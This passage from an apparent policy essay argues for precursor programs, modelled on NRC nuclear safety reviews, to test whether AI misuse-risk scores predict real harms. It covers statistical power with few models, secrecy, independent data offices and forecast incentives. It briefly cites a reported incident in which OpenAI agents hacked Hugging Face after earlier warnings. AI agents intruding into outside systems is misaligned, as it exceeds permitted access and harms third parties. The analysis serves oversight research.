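| $100,000 to $10 million | 2.1 | 1.4 |
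| Over $10 million | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Someone who saw only the small intrusions would get a factor of 2.0 either way. The first result gives some reason to think the score also predicts intrusions larger than any in the data, while the second suggests it predicts little beyond petty crime. There is no reason to assume the first pattern, since Barnett's airline figures showed nothing like it.

Ratios are better than correlations for this comparison. Even if a higher score doubled the risk of both large and small intrusions, large intrusions would have a lower correlation with the scores because they are rarer. Their rarity would make the ratio less certain, but not systematically smaller.

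Even the first result would require extrapolating from losses of $10 million to a catastrophe. That would be less of a stretch than extrapolating from phishing emails, and researchers could narrow the gap further by including intrusions that caused small losses but nearly did much more damage. To include them, researchers would need precursor scores that experts agree on.

### Ten models are not enough

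There are few leading AI models, which limits what a comparison between them can show. With ten independent models, the correlation between scores and harms has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Independent models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of ten models would reach significance only about one time in three. An 80% chance would require about 29 models. A study of ten that finds no significant correlation would therefore be weak evidence that the test doesn't work.

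Models also aren't independent, because a company may release several versions of one model with similar training, safeguards and customers. If a study's ten models are five pairs of nearly identical ones, it has little more information than it would get from five models. With five models, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

Researchers could get more evidence from each model by forecasting several kinds of misuse separately, as Williams and colleagues did. A forecast that a model will double the number of attacks on newly published software flaws but leave phishing unchanged would be wrong if attacks didn't double or if phishing changed. Ten models and six kinds of misuse would give 60 forecasts to check. These would provide more evidence than ten forecasts, one per model, but less than 60 independent ones, because a model that becomes popular with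 criminals will probably lead to more misuse of every kind.

### Who could run such a study?

Screening reports for a precursor program need not take much work. In 2024 the NRC program reviewed 165 reports from power plants, dropped 141 after a first look and examined 24 as potential precursors. If analysts could drop the same share of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied, about 125 would remain. But each would take longer to analyze than a nuclear event, because analysts would have no ready-made model to adjust.

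Secrecy is a harder problem. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* has a public database of every precursor since the program began, but a similar database for AI could show attackers which defenses are weak. Developers also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company that had published a forecast of 60 intrusions might expect the forecast to be cited in court. Sattison names confidential business information and fear of repercussions as barriers that any precursor program must address.

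One solution is to give the data to a body that neither regulates the industry nor belongs to it. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics does something like this for offshore oil and gas. Its *Precursor Safety Data Publications* lists annual reports on failures of safety equipment. A similar office for AI could keep forecasts sealed until the end of the year, match them with harms and publish only the results for each model. The new reporting laws would not supply enough small cases, so the office would also need data from developers, security firms and insurers.

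The office would have to decide for itself what to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the intrusion, but only the events of July 7 to 13. That period excluded the warnings in May and June, and an analyst scoring the event would need to know why no one stopped the tests in response. The NRC's commissioners also valued independence from regulators. When they moved the precursor program to the agency's research office in 1998, they insisted that it remain separate from plant licensing.

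Rewards and penalties for forecasts could also do harm. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that regulators ask developers to predict the results of tests they haven't yet run, and treat poor predictions as a reason for caution. Underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes only underestimates will encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind a forecast, or penalizing developers who repeatedly overestimate.

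A developer that has predicted few intrusions may also be tempted to make its forecast appear accurate by not looking for them. Someone else should therefore count the harms. Insurers and security firms could begin with the random sample of intrusions, which needs no cooperation from AI developers and would provide a baseline for later forecasts.
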